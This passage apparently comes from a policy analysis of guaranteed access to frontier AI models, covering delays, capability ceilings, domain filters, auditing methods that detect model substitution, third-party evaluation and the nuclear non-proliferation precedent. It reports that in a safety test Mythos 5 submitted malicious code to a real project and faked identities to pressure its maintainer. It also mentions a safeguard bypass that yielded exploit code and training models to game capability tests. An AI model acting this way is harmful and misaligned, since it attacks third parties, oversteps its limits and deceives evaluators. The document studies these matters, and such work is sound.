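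The calendar extends exactly *D* months ahead. With a six-month delay, the recipient sees half as far, so it gets better models but has less time to plan for them. In either case, it can't know what the supplier's companies will release after that. Even the date the delay starts can be uncertain by a few days or weeks. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI said the broadly available version of Astra was coming soon but declined to be more specific, Axios reported.

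Still, this is much more regular than what the market provides. The American lead over China averages seven months, but Epoch AI found that it has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023. A recipient that relied on Chinese models would have had to plan for any delay in that range.

Under a time delay, the supplier takes on the uncertainty that the recipient avoids, because it promises to deliver models that don't exist yet. A supplier that agreed to a 12-month delay in September 2025, when GPT-5 was the best model, could not have known that it was committing to hand over a model with Critical cyber capabilities two years later. It would get a year's notice once that model came out at home, but by then it could only deliver the model, renegotiate or break its promise. Under a ceiling, the supplier knows from the start the most dangerous capabilities it will ever have to share, if its tests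 work.

### Domain rules are unpredictable at the level of a request

The same notation works for each domain separately. A supplier could set no limit for health, a ceiling for biology research and a delay for cyber, and each domain would then have its own gap. Companies mostly restrict a domain by sending risky requests to a weaker model, so the agreement has to specify what happens to that model over time.

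OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that when GPT-5.3-Codex came out, automated monitors sent high-risk cyber traffic to GPT-5.2. The two models differed by about three ECI points in general capability. If a supplier kept GPT-5.2 as the fallback until October 2026, the difference from Astra would be about 14 points. A fixed fallback therefore works like a ceiling within its domain, while one that the supplier keeps replacing with newer models works more like a delay. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback for Fable 5's biology filters, which cut the difference in general capability from about five points to one. A recipient with no right to such updates can't tell whether it has been promised a ceiling or a delay.

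A recipient state also can't tell in advance which requests the filters will catch. OpenAI expected its rerouting to affect only a very small portion of traffic. But it warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse or unauthorised behaviour and interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity, including long-running agent tasks. According to Axios, a ChatGPT user may be asked to review the flagged action, while an API task stops. A government that builds a model into its own software would normally use the API.

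Even a filter that rarely makes mistakes can interrupt most long tasks. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a filter wrongly stops one step in a thousand. It would almost never stop a single question by mistake, but an agent that takes 1,000 steps to reconcile a hospital's records would have about a 63% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.999^1000), assuming that the errors are independent. The ministry could therefore see most of its long jobs fail even though the supplier accurately reports an error rate of only 0.1%.

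## What each side can verify

A ministry whose long jobs keep stopping will want to know whether the filter is stopping them by mistake or the supplier is giving foreign customers a worse service. Every rule depends on claims like these, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Rule | Claim | Who can check it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | The model went on general release on the stated date | Anyone | Announcements, press reports, customers' first use |
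| Fixed delay | The delivered model is the one released | The recipient, if it has answers from the original | Statistical comparison of answers |
| Capability ceiling | The withheld model is above the threshold | Someone with access to that model | Capability tests |
| Capability ceiling | The supplier delivers every model below the threshold | The recipient, for models on general release | List of releases, test results |
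| Domain-differentiated access | Users in permitted fields get the same quality as the supplier's own users | The recipient, if it also has an account in the supplier state | The same tasks on both accounts |
| Domain-differentiated access | Restricted requests go to the agreed fallback model | The recipient, in part | Comparison of answers in the restricted field |

### Whether the delivered model is the released one

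Under a delay, the recipient can easily verify when the waiting period began, because the supplier can't plausibly deny when its own customers started using the model. It is harder for the recipient to check that it gets the same model six months later. A recipient that uses the model through an interface sees only text, so the supplier could substitute an older or smaller model, or a compressed copy that costs less to run.

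Simple checks of which model a provider is running don't work well. A provider can instruct a model to give a false name, as Cai, Shi and colleagues showed in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). They also compared commercial services with their own copies of two open models on 100 questions. Even with random sampling switched off, the answers never matched exactly, because the hardware and software differed.

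Auditors therefore compare many answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the same prompts several times to a reference model and to the interface under test. For any two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. Call this count *k*, and write *p* and *p′* for two answers from the reference and *q* and *q′* for two from the interface. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, compares average similarities:

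*MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]*

If one model produced all the answers, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, so the result is close to zero. To find out how large a value could arise by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the result each time.

Using ten answers to each of 25 prompts, and with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected compressed and watermarked versions of a model with a median probability of 77.4%. Complete swaps were easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test always caught a swap, except between some pairs of Llama models, where it succeeded only about three-quarters of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. They found that 11 gave answers that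 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. A difference doesn't prove cheating, since a faulty setting can also cause one.

The recipient could run this test without holding the weights, because it can use earlier answers from the same interface as the reference. Its embassy in the supplier state could collect these answers on release day and save them until delivery. The 250 answers total about 12,500 tokens, too few to help anyone train a rival model. The agreement would have to permit this collection. It would also have to fix the sampling settings and any standing instructions to the model, because otherwise an honest supplier could fail the test.

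### When the supplier tries to avoid detection

A supplier can cheat by mixing genuine and substitute answers. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large model's answers with those of a compressed copy, the maximum mean discrepancy test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest provider. A supplier could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Very cheap methods are weak on this point. The one in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by patterns in their single-token answers, such as the numbers they pick most often when asked for a random one. A health ministry would rarely make such requests repeatedly, so a supplier could spot them.

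*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a better test for partial substitution. The auditor runs the claimed model and scores each returned answer by how improbable it is under that model, relative to the model's typical output. Legitimate differences in settings shift all the scores together, so the auditor first corrects for them by choosing the sampling temperature that brings the average score to zero. After this correction, individual answers from a substitute model still stand out as improbable. The auditor counts the answers that score more than three standard deviations above the expected level and compares that count with what legitimate configurations produce.

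The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 apparently honest services. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. It did worst when the substitute was the previous version of the same model. When that version came from its developer's own platform and ran with default settings, the test never caught a 10% substitution and caught a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. This is a serious gap for an access guarantee, because an older version is the substitute a supplier is most likely to have running already.

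Even a good test needs rules for what counts as a violation. Suppose the recipient tests once a month, with a false-alarm rate of 6.9% and independent errors. An honest supplier would have about a 58% chance of failing at least once in a year. If the recipient complains only when the supplier also fails an immediate retest, that chance falls to about 6%. A cheating supplier that fails each test 69% of the time would still have about an 86% chance of failing both tests in the same month at least once in three months.

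The recipient can't run *API-TAIL*'s test itself, because the auditor needs the weights. Cai and colleagues see more promise in hardware that attests to what it runs. The supplier would publish a digital fingerprint of the weights on release day, and the chips serving the recipient would later certify that the weights they had loaded matched it. In a trial with a small model and 64 simultaneous requests, this protection reduced throughput by less than 3%. But the recipient would have to trust the chip maker, and a suspicious recipient may not feel much safer if the supplier state is the United States and the chip maker is an American company such as Nvidia.

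None of these methods measures the quality of the service. A supplier could run the right model and pass every identity test, but still answer slowly, cut the daily allowance to a tenth, shorten the longest permitted document or leave out tools that domestic customers use. The recipient can check most of this by timing responses and counting requests if the agreement states the service levels. The agreement should define those levels relative to what domestic customers get, or a shortage of computing power in the supplier state will look like a breach.

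### Judging a model that the recipient may not use

Under a ceiling, the recipient has no delivered model to test. It has to decide whether to believe that a model it can't use is too dangerous to share, and the supplier has a reason to exaggerate. Let *A* be the advantage the supplier gains by withholding a harmless model, *S* the lost sales, *q* the chance that someone exposes the false claim, and *R* the cost of exposure. Exaggerating pays if

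*A > S + qR*

Without outside testing, *q* is close to zero and only lost sales restrain the supplier. That restraint is weak because the company loses the sales while the state gains the advantage. The company may also benefit from a reputation for building dangerous models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that some observers regarded the release of Mythos as a publicity stunt.

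The recipient can judge a model more easily if it is on general release in the supplier state, because academics, journalists and security firms there will publish what they find. Their evidence is incomplete because they use the model with its safeguards on, while the threshold may concern what it can do without them. If only selected partners may use the model, the recipient has to rely almost entirely on what the supplier says about it.

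Publishing the tests and the scores would at least show the recipient what the supplier means by "dangerous". But a detailed test of help with biological weapons can teach someone how to make one. Publishing a test also makes its scores easier to manipulate. A company that wants foreign sales could train its model to score low on the published questions while keeping the underlying ability, and a state that wants to withhold the model could have it trained on those questions until it scores high. The parties can reduce both problems by publishing the method and a few harmless examples while keeping the questions secret. A cyber test carries less risk of disclosure than a biological one because it can use an invented network with deliberately planted flaws.

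The recipient could write the tests instead and send them to the supplier. The supplier couldn't prepare for them, but the recipient wants the model to score low, so it has a reason to choose tasks the model will fail. Writing a demanding test on biological weapons would also reveal how much the recipient knows, which few governments would want. Recipient-written tests are more useful as a supplement, to check whether a model that scored high also does well on tasks the supplier has never seen.

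Supervised testing on the supplier's premises would let the recipient's experts question the model directly, without taking away a record of its answers. They could vary a task when a result looked suspicious, which a fixed test doesn't allow. The supplier would still be showing dangerous material to foreign specialists, who can remember it. The experts would also need some proof that the model they were testing was the withheld one. This is the identity problem again, but attested hardware would help in this setting.

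A trusted third-party evaluator avoids some of these difficulties. It could have full access to the model, keep its test questions secret, and tell the recipient only whether the model exceeds the ceiling and how confident the evaluator is in that result. Neither side could choose the tests to suit itself, but measurement error would still make results near the ceiling uncertain.

### Britain's AI Security Institute in 2026

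Britain's AISI is the closest example of such an evaluator. Britain has no major frontier developer and relies on voluntary agreements for access, so its position resembles a recipient's, although it has promised nothing in return. After AISI tested Mythos in April, the UK government reported in an open letter to business leaders that the institute had found the model substantially better at cyber offence than any it had assessed before. A foreign government had thus independently confirmed the danger Anthropic cited for restricting the model, without publishing instructions for an attack.

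Outside testing can also cause harm. In July, AISI ran a cyber evaluation of Mythos 5 with the usual safeguards switched off. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that the targets were not real. AISI published these findings about its own evaluation, which is a good sign for its independence. But if a well-funded institute can lose control of a test, there is a strong case for giving access to a few qualified evaluators rather than letting every recipient run dangerous models on its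 own systems.

AISI's access to models before release was not guaranteed. Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without giving it to AISI, the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint relays that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that officials wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the account to Bloomberg.

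AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The administration soon dropped its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in a Reuters story that The Straits Times ran on October 12 as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A British minister confirmed in October that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked about the access, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports.

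A supplier state may have a defensible reason to test a new model first, since the model could expose flaws in the state's own networks. But under a capability ceiling, even a few weeks without outside testing lets the supplier declare a model too dangerous to share when nobody abroad can check. An evaluator whose access depends on the supplier's goodwill is least reliable when the two states disagree, which is when the recipient needs it most. The agreement would have to give the evaluator a right of access to the withheld model by a fixed date and specify what happens if the supplier misses that date. The claim of danger could then lapse, but the supplier would be reluctant to accept this for a model it really considers dangerous, so an automatic financial penalty may be more realistic.

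### What a legal right to evaluate adds

The European Union has written such rights into law. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information and documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if those documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks, according to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website. The European Commission's *Article 92* page adds that the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A request must state its reasons, a deadline and the fines for failing to comply, according to the text reproduced in Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations*.

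Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that a draft of the detailed rules mentioned access to model weights and the infrastructure that hosts a model. With the weights, evaluators could run the stronger identity tests and test capabilities without the supplier's filters.

AISI had no comparable right to insist on seeing Mythos 5.1. RUSI draws a similar contrast between the European powers, which have a published legal basis, and the American order of June 2026, which uses a classified threshold to determine the government's early access. But RUSI also finds no shared understanding of what "adequate" access for an evaluator means, and reports that companies are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator.

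The EU's powers under the AI Act would also be of limited use under a ceiling, because the Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, and a withheld model isn't on the recipient's market. A recipient that copied the Act into its own law could inspect the models it received, but probably not those it was denied. Fines give the EU some leverage because companies want to sell there, but a company can't hand over a model if its own government forbids the export. The supplier state would therefore have to accept a duty to open withheld models to evaluation, which a recipient's domestic law can't impose.

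### Testing for equal quality in permitted fields

Under domain rules, the supplier may nominally keep its promise while giving the recipient worse answers. The recipient has to show that its doctors get answers from a medical model that are as good as those given to doctors in the supplier state. An identity test on general prompts can miss a difference, because filters can change only the requests in one field or from one kind of user.

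According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic apologised in June 2026 for invisible limits on Fable 5, which applied to users it suspected of trying to replicate its technology. The company's reason was understandable, and most users probably never met the limits, but a user who did would have received a weaker answer without knowing it and might have blamed the question or the model. A ministry can count how often a visible fallback replaces the best model, but it can find a hidden limit only by comparing its answers with someone else's.

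A parity test compares the service provided to two accounts, one in the recipient state and one held by an ordinary customer in the supplier state. Testers send the same tasks through both at about the same time, and graders score the answers without knowing which account they came from. The tasks should cover each permitted field and the languages the recipient's officials use, because a test in English could miss a filter that malfunctions in Swahili. Testers should also record refusals, interruptions and waiting times.

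Testers need many tasks to detect a small difference between accounts. If the domestic account succeeds on 80% of tasks and the recipient's on 75%, they need about 1,100 tasks per account to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the recipient's rate is 70%, they need only about 290. Using identical tasks on both accounts usually lowers these numbers, because some variation between tasks cancels out. A small test that finds no difference proves little, so the agreement should name the largest gap it tolerates, such as three percentage points, and require enough tasks to rule out anything larger.

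Parity tests send thousands of systematic, repeated questions, which looks much like distillation, the behaviour that triggered Fable 5's hidden limits. If the recipient registers its test accounts to avoid suspicion, the supplier knows which accounts to treat well. It would be better for the recipient to spread the tests across many normal accounts and resend a random sample of real requests, with patients' details removed. The supplier would have to agree in advance not to treat that pattern as an attack.

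### What the supplier has to know

The supplier needs to check the recipient too. Under all three rules, it has to find out whether the recipient has really given up its frontier programme, but the rules differ in how much the supplier must know about individual users.

Under a delay, the supplier has to identify who is covered until the interval ends, so that people in the recipient state don't get new models early through foreign accounts. It doesn't need to know what they use the model for. Under a ceiling, it has to identify who is covered for as long as the model stays above the threshold, and a leak does more damage because the withheld models are the dangerous ones. Companies aren't well prepared for either. The Council on Foreign Relations says the June suspension covered all users because Anthropic could not screen them by nationality, and that unauthorised parties had reportedly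 gained access to restricted models.

Domain rules require much more checking, because the supplier has to vet each specialist and monitor their requests after approving them. The supplier's records of a health ministry's requests could reveal unpublished research or weaknesses in the country's defences against disease. If the ministry refuses to let a foreign company keep such records, its virologists will probably get only the weaker model.

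## Why recipient states would accept or refuse each design

Before deciding to sign, a recipient state has to compare the promised access with what it could get without the agreement, and allow for the chance that the supplier will later cut off that access. Parity tests and inspections matter only once it has decided to sign.

### The participation condition

Write *V* for the yearly value of access under the agreed rule and *W* for the yearly value of the recipient's best alternative, after paying for it. That alternative may be its own programme, a joint programme with other states, or open-weight models. Write *B* for the yearly value of what the recipient has left while the supplier is withholding service, minus the damage from the interruption. If such cut-offs take up a share *p* of the time, the recipient gains from signing only if

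*(1 − p)V + pB > W*

which is the same as

*V − W > (W − B) × p/(1 − p)*

The right-hand side is the premium the recipient should demand for the risk of a cut-off. The table shows how much access would have to be worth if the best alternative is worth 100. All the figures are invented.

| Share of time without access | *V* needed if *B* = 40 | *V* needed if *B* = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 103 | 101 |
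| 10% | 107 | 102 |
| 30% | 126 | 109 |

A recipient whose best alternative is an open-weight model can download it soon after a cut-off, so *B* is close to *W* and the risk matters little. But a state that closed a serious programme to get the guarantee can't rebuild it quickly. The risk therefore matters most to states with strong programmes, whose restraint the supplier values most.

Anton Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, distinguishes three ways a foreign supplier can let a country down. It can raise prices or weaken the product, ration the service when computing power is short, or stop supplying altogether. The first two reduce *V*, while *p* measures a complete stop. Leicht recommends buying from several vendors and hosts. He also suggests that European allies keep a developer such as France's Mistral as a shared fallback, even if its models trail the frontier.

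A fallback of this kind raises *B*, so the recipient can accept a less generous guarantee. The agreement would have to allow the fallback by banning only frontier models. The supplier may hesitate, because a company that trains capable models below the frontier would also be well placed to restart a frontier programme.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

The supplier has its own participation condition, and Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse both sides together. Their working paper models a race between two states, a leader and a laggard that starts some number of discoveries behind. The states play the same round repeatedly:

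1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. If a state has reached "transformative AI", which lies an unknown number of discoveries ahead, the race ends. The winner collects a benefit in every later round, and the loser bears a cost.
4. Otherwise, the state in the lead decides how many of its extra discoveries to share.

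Both states earn income from what they know. The leader keeps all the income from a discovery that only it has, but splits that income with the other state once both have it, so sharing costs the leader money.

Under a sharing deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader withholds only the final discovery, transformative AI. If either state breaks the deal, both return to competing permanently. The leader gains a guaranteed win, the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and both have fewer accidents.

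Whether this is enough to prevent a race depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one worked example, the deal holds when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, the laggard would rather race because it might win. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather race because it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable and reaching transformative AI first matters a great deal. If the penalty for losing in that example is much smaller, the leader would not share at any gap. If ordinary discoveries are worth very little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. If they are worth too much, no deal can stop the race.

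The constant distance in this deal resembles a fixed delay. Stafford and Trager suggest that a real agreement could require the leader to hand over all its research up to a certain date. They also examine a version in which the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader shares one at fixed intervals, and another in which the laggard could do research in secret. Both versions still work for some values of the model's parameters. The second works, for example, when transformative AI is far off or accidents would be very harmful.

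An access guarantee differs from this deal in an important way, since the leader in Stafford and Trager's model shares knowledge. They also considered cash payments and found cases in which sharing works but payments fail. In those cases, a laggard that took the money would fall further behind until the leader could stop paying without fear of a new race. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it always keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing.

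Stafford and Trager mention API access in a footnote as another way to compensate the laggard, but they don't analyse it. By their own logic, it is closer to cash. A state that sends requests to a foreign model doesn't learn how to build one, and it becomes less able to rejoin the race while it waits. Under any of the three rules, the supplier's promise would therefore become less credible each year unless the recipient had some other leverage over the supplier. The recipient might use foreign coding agents to restart its programme faster, but Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing frontier rivals.

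The model also includes only two states. In reality, a third country may publish open-weight models, which raises *W* and weakens the leader's threat to stop sharing.

### What each rule offers over time

A capability ceiling is most attractive before the crossing date. Afterwards *V* stops growing, while frontier and open-weight models keep improving. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to eight months, they pass the ceiling less than a year after the crossing date. From then on, a state willing to use open-weight models gains no general capability from the guarantee.

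Such a state could download the open models without leaving the agreement, since it promised only not to build frontier models. As the gap to the supplier's best model widens, the state has more reason to break that promise but less chance of catching up. In Stafford and Trager's model, a larger gap makes the laggard more willing to give up the race. A ceiling might therefore last for years with an unhappy recipient that is too far behind to leave. A state with a strong programme should foresee this and refuse the ceiling, or insist on a right to renegotiate after the crossing date.

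Under a fixed delay, the gap between the recipient's models and open-weight models stays roughly the same from year to year. If the delay is shorter than the open-weight models' lag behind the frontier, the recipient keeps a lead over what it could download. With a six-month delay and an eight-month lag, that lead is about two points on the ECI at the current pace of progress. If the lag falls to four months, the delayed models are worse than the open-weight ones.

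The recipient also agrees to stay behind the frontier for as long as the agreement lasts. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that this could be very expensive, because AI will let smaller advantages decide which firms win. He points to high-frequency trading, where firms spend heavily to save microseconds. A recipient's bank or software company using last year's model would compete with American firms using this year's. He admits that nobody knows how many industries will work this way. The objection is much weaker for a public hospital, which doesn't lose its patients to a foreign hospital with a newer model.

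A delay looks better to recipient states if the market becomes more restrictive. In *Cut Off*, Leicht predicts that American security agencies will get each new frontier model first, followed by trusted defenders and then by firms that pass strict checks. Everyone else would get it some months later, often only through a limited product such as a chatbot. Guaranteed access after six months would then be nearly as good as what ordinary customers abroad could buy, and more dependable. Leicht also expects shortages, because serving each additional user of a frontier model takes a lot of computing power. The service levels in a guarantee would therefore have to specify how much use the state gets.

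Domain-differentiated access divides a government. A health ministry can be pleased with a medical model that is better than its current tools, but a defence ministry or cyber agency has to compare its tools with an attacker's. Leicht argues that a country needs AI about as good as its adversaries have, and like Ferren he expects adversaries to get strong models whatever the supplier does. If the agreement restricts cyber help, the health ministry may want to sign while the security ministries want to refuse, and the security ministries are likely to have more influence over a decision about national dependence.

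The public complaints of 2026 fit this pattern, since finance ministers, central banks and cyber officials were the ones who asked for Mythos. But the complaints are weak evidence about relative priorities, because Mythos was mainly a cyber model and health ministries had less reason to ask for it.

### The order of June 12

The June 2026 cut-off gave other governments their first real evidence about *p*. According to *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It cited national security authorities but did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide that day. National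 Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The cause turned out to be narrow. Anthropic said Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, produce code for exploiting one. When Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, those models found the same flaws. If that account is right, foreign users lost the model over help they could have got elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it published the list of models it had tested.

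The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1. Selected American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier, but Anthropic gave no date for restoring access to its foreign partners.

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, about 5% of a year. On the invented figures above, a recipient that expected the same every year would need access to be worth only 1 to 3% more than its alternative to accept. The loss was also partial, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. A government can plan for a 19-day interruption. It is harder to plan for the next order, which could last as long as two years, because this one came without notice, published criteria or an end date.

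A treaty could forbid such orders, but the supplier would almost certainly demand an exception for national security, the reason cited in June. To lower *p*, the treaty would have to limit that exception, for instance by requiring a notice period or automatic compensation.

Leicht infers in *The Moonshot* that Washington was dealing with a domestic security problem, chose export controls because they were quick, and hadn't seriously considered the effect on allies. The letter contained no such explanation. If he is right, good relations with the supplier offer a recipient little protection.

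### How governments and companies responded

Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Anthropic also promised American agencies more early access to test models and safeguards before broad release. Foreign customers have no say in that process, although it may determine when they get a model. OpenAI complied with a request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

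The evidence on talks between governments is thinner. The Armenian news site mitk.am, in *ՆԱՏՕ-ի գագաթնաժողովի շուրջ արհեստական բանականության անվտանգության հարցեր են առաջանում* (2026), says that wider allied access to Mythos reportedly came up at the G7 summit in France, where the heads of leading American AI companies had lunch with the attending leaders. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul, in *Inteligența artificială ar putea fi folosită de Donald Trump ca armă*, says the controls were lifted after discussions at that summit. That timing doesn't show that allied pressure worked, and Ghaffary and Eastland attribute the reversal to Anthropic easing White House concerns about how easily users could get around the safeguards.

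*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Politico report that President Trump would arrive at the NATO summit in Ankara on July 7 and 8 with unusual leverage, because Washington decides which allies can use the most advanced models. This was a journalist's assessment, and it doesn't show that he used access to bargain at the summit. In the official text, quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *NATO allies reaffirm commitment to Article 5 of Washington Treaty*, the allies declare that they are "adopting powerful AI models", but the quoted passage doesn't specify whose models these are or on what terms.

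European governments were already looking for alternatives. IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons* describes a partnership on military AI between Mistral and the German defence company Helsing. The companies agreed on it in 2025, before the June order. That year, the European Commission also announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres, and the British government promised up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit. These plans show that both wanted to depend less on foreign suppliers, but neither sum would pay for a frontier programme.

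IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that venture capitalists and technology leaders warned that the freeze gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. They predicted how companies would compete, not that the Chinese government would offer to supply states that had lost access. Leicht doubts that open models are a dependable fallback, because China could stop publishing them once other countries rely on them.

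### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht proposes in *Cut Off* that American allies gain leverage by offering American companies cheap energy and other favourable terms for building data centres, in exchange for contracts guaranteeing access to frontier models. If a company broke its contract, the host could cut power to its expensive data centre. If the US government ordered companies to withdraw model access, it would face angry lobbying from its own technology industry.

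This would give a recipient continuing leverage over its supplier, which plain API access doesn't. But a contract with a company doesn't bind the company's government. In June Anthropic obeyed the order immediately, even though that meant withdrawing a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A larger group of companies with money at stake abroad might have shortened the 19 days, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the order. Hosting also creates a security problem for the supplier, which has to keep model weights in foreign buildings. Leicht acknowledges that many countries have not begun to think about securing data centres to the necessary standard.

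### Building a model together

The alternative is for recipient states to build a frontier model themselves. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates that a coalition of allied states would need roughly $500 billion over four years to do so.

| Item | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them | 275–300 |
| Measures to keep public support, such as energy subsidies and payments to host regions | 80 |
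| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power at the start | 25 |
| Energy, grid improvements and power plants | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht calls the total an informed guess and warns that his chip figures could be far off. He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia could form the core, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. The project would have to buy chips from Nvidia, and the US government would have reasons to block the sale. To deter that, the coalition would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need. With luck, the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after launch.

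Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen, because few governments would risk so much money on a technology they still regard as speculative. He also doesn't think a cheaper project that stays a few months behind the frontier is an answer to an American lockdown. If the United States restricts its best models, the project can't reach or copy them. If the United States doesn't restrict them, importing them makes more sense.

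By his estimate, a frontier programme costs too much to be most states' best alternative, so *W* in the participation condition is the value of open-weight models, and these states give up little by signing. But a supplier has little reason to pay for restraint from a state that could never have competed. It has more reason to make a good offer to a coalition that could plausibly raise $500 billion, though that coalition would also be the hardest to satisfy.

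Hatz, Wan and Andersson Lipcsey are more hopeful about a joint programme in *Access is Not Safety* (Uppsala University). Their multinational partnership would start with a few countries that pool computing power, energy, researchers and data. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon electricity and research talent. Such pooling is easier than it was a few years ago because distributed training lets data centres in different countries work on the same model. They concede that Europe has only about a tenth of America's operational AI computing power, and that nobody has yet shown the newer techniques working at the scale of the largest frontier models.

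Hatz and colleagues mainly argue that a country which only uses a model has no influence over how its developer trains and tests it, while a partner in a joint programme would have some. They point to the alarming behaviour of Mythos 5 in British cyber tests. Even guaranteed access with no delay, ceiling or restricted domains would not provide this influence. A partnership might still race as hard as the companies do, and Hatz and colleagues accept that it would not automatically favour safety.

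They write that European organisations received Mythos 5 on June 2, but Anthropic released that model a week later, so the organisations presumably had access to Mythos Preview.

### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the closest historical test of whether states will give up one technology for access to another. In Stafford and Trager's account, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to states that did not have it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the version the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 included new guarantees on peaceful uses. Article IV commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological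 information" for peaceful purposes.

Historians disagree about how much of a bargain this was. Stafford and Trager cite Swango, who argues that the United States hadn't committed itself to helping treaty members and also shared technology with some states outside the treaty. They reply that the promise was essential for winning over states that had to give something up. Both claims can be true, which matters to a recipient of AI access because a promise can be necessary to get signatures and still leave the supplier free to decide what it delivers.

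Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't settle which technologies suppliers had to share. The difficult cases were enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 1978 guidelines asked members to show restraint in exporting these two technologies, while trade in reactors continued. This was a form of domain-differentiated access, but the guidelines didn't define "restraint", so a state couldn't know what it had to do to qualify.

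In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that didn't already have a full-scale working plant. In June 2011 the group agreed on written criteria instead of this permanent division. A recipient had to belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it, have no serious breach of its inspection duties on record, and accept wider inspections under the Additional Protocol. Even then, suppliers were to provide enrichment plants on terms that kept the recipient from copying them, much as an AI company can sell a model's answers while keeping its weights.

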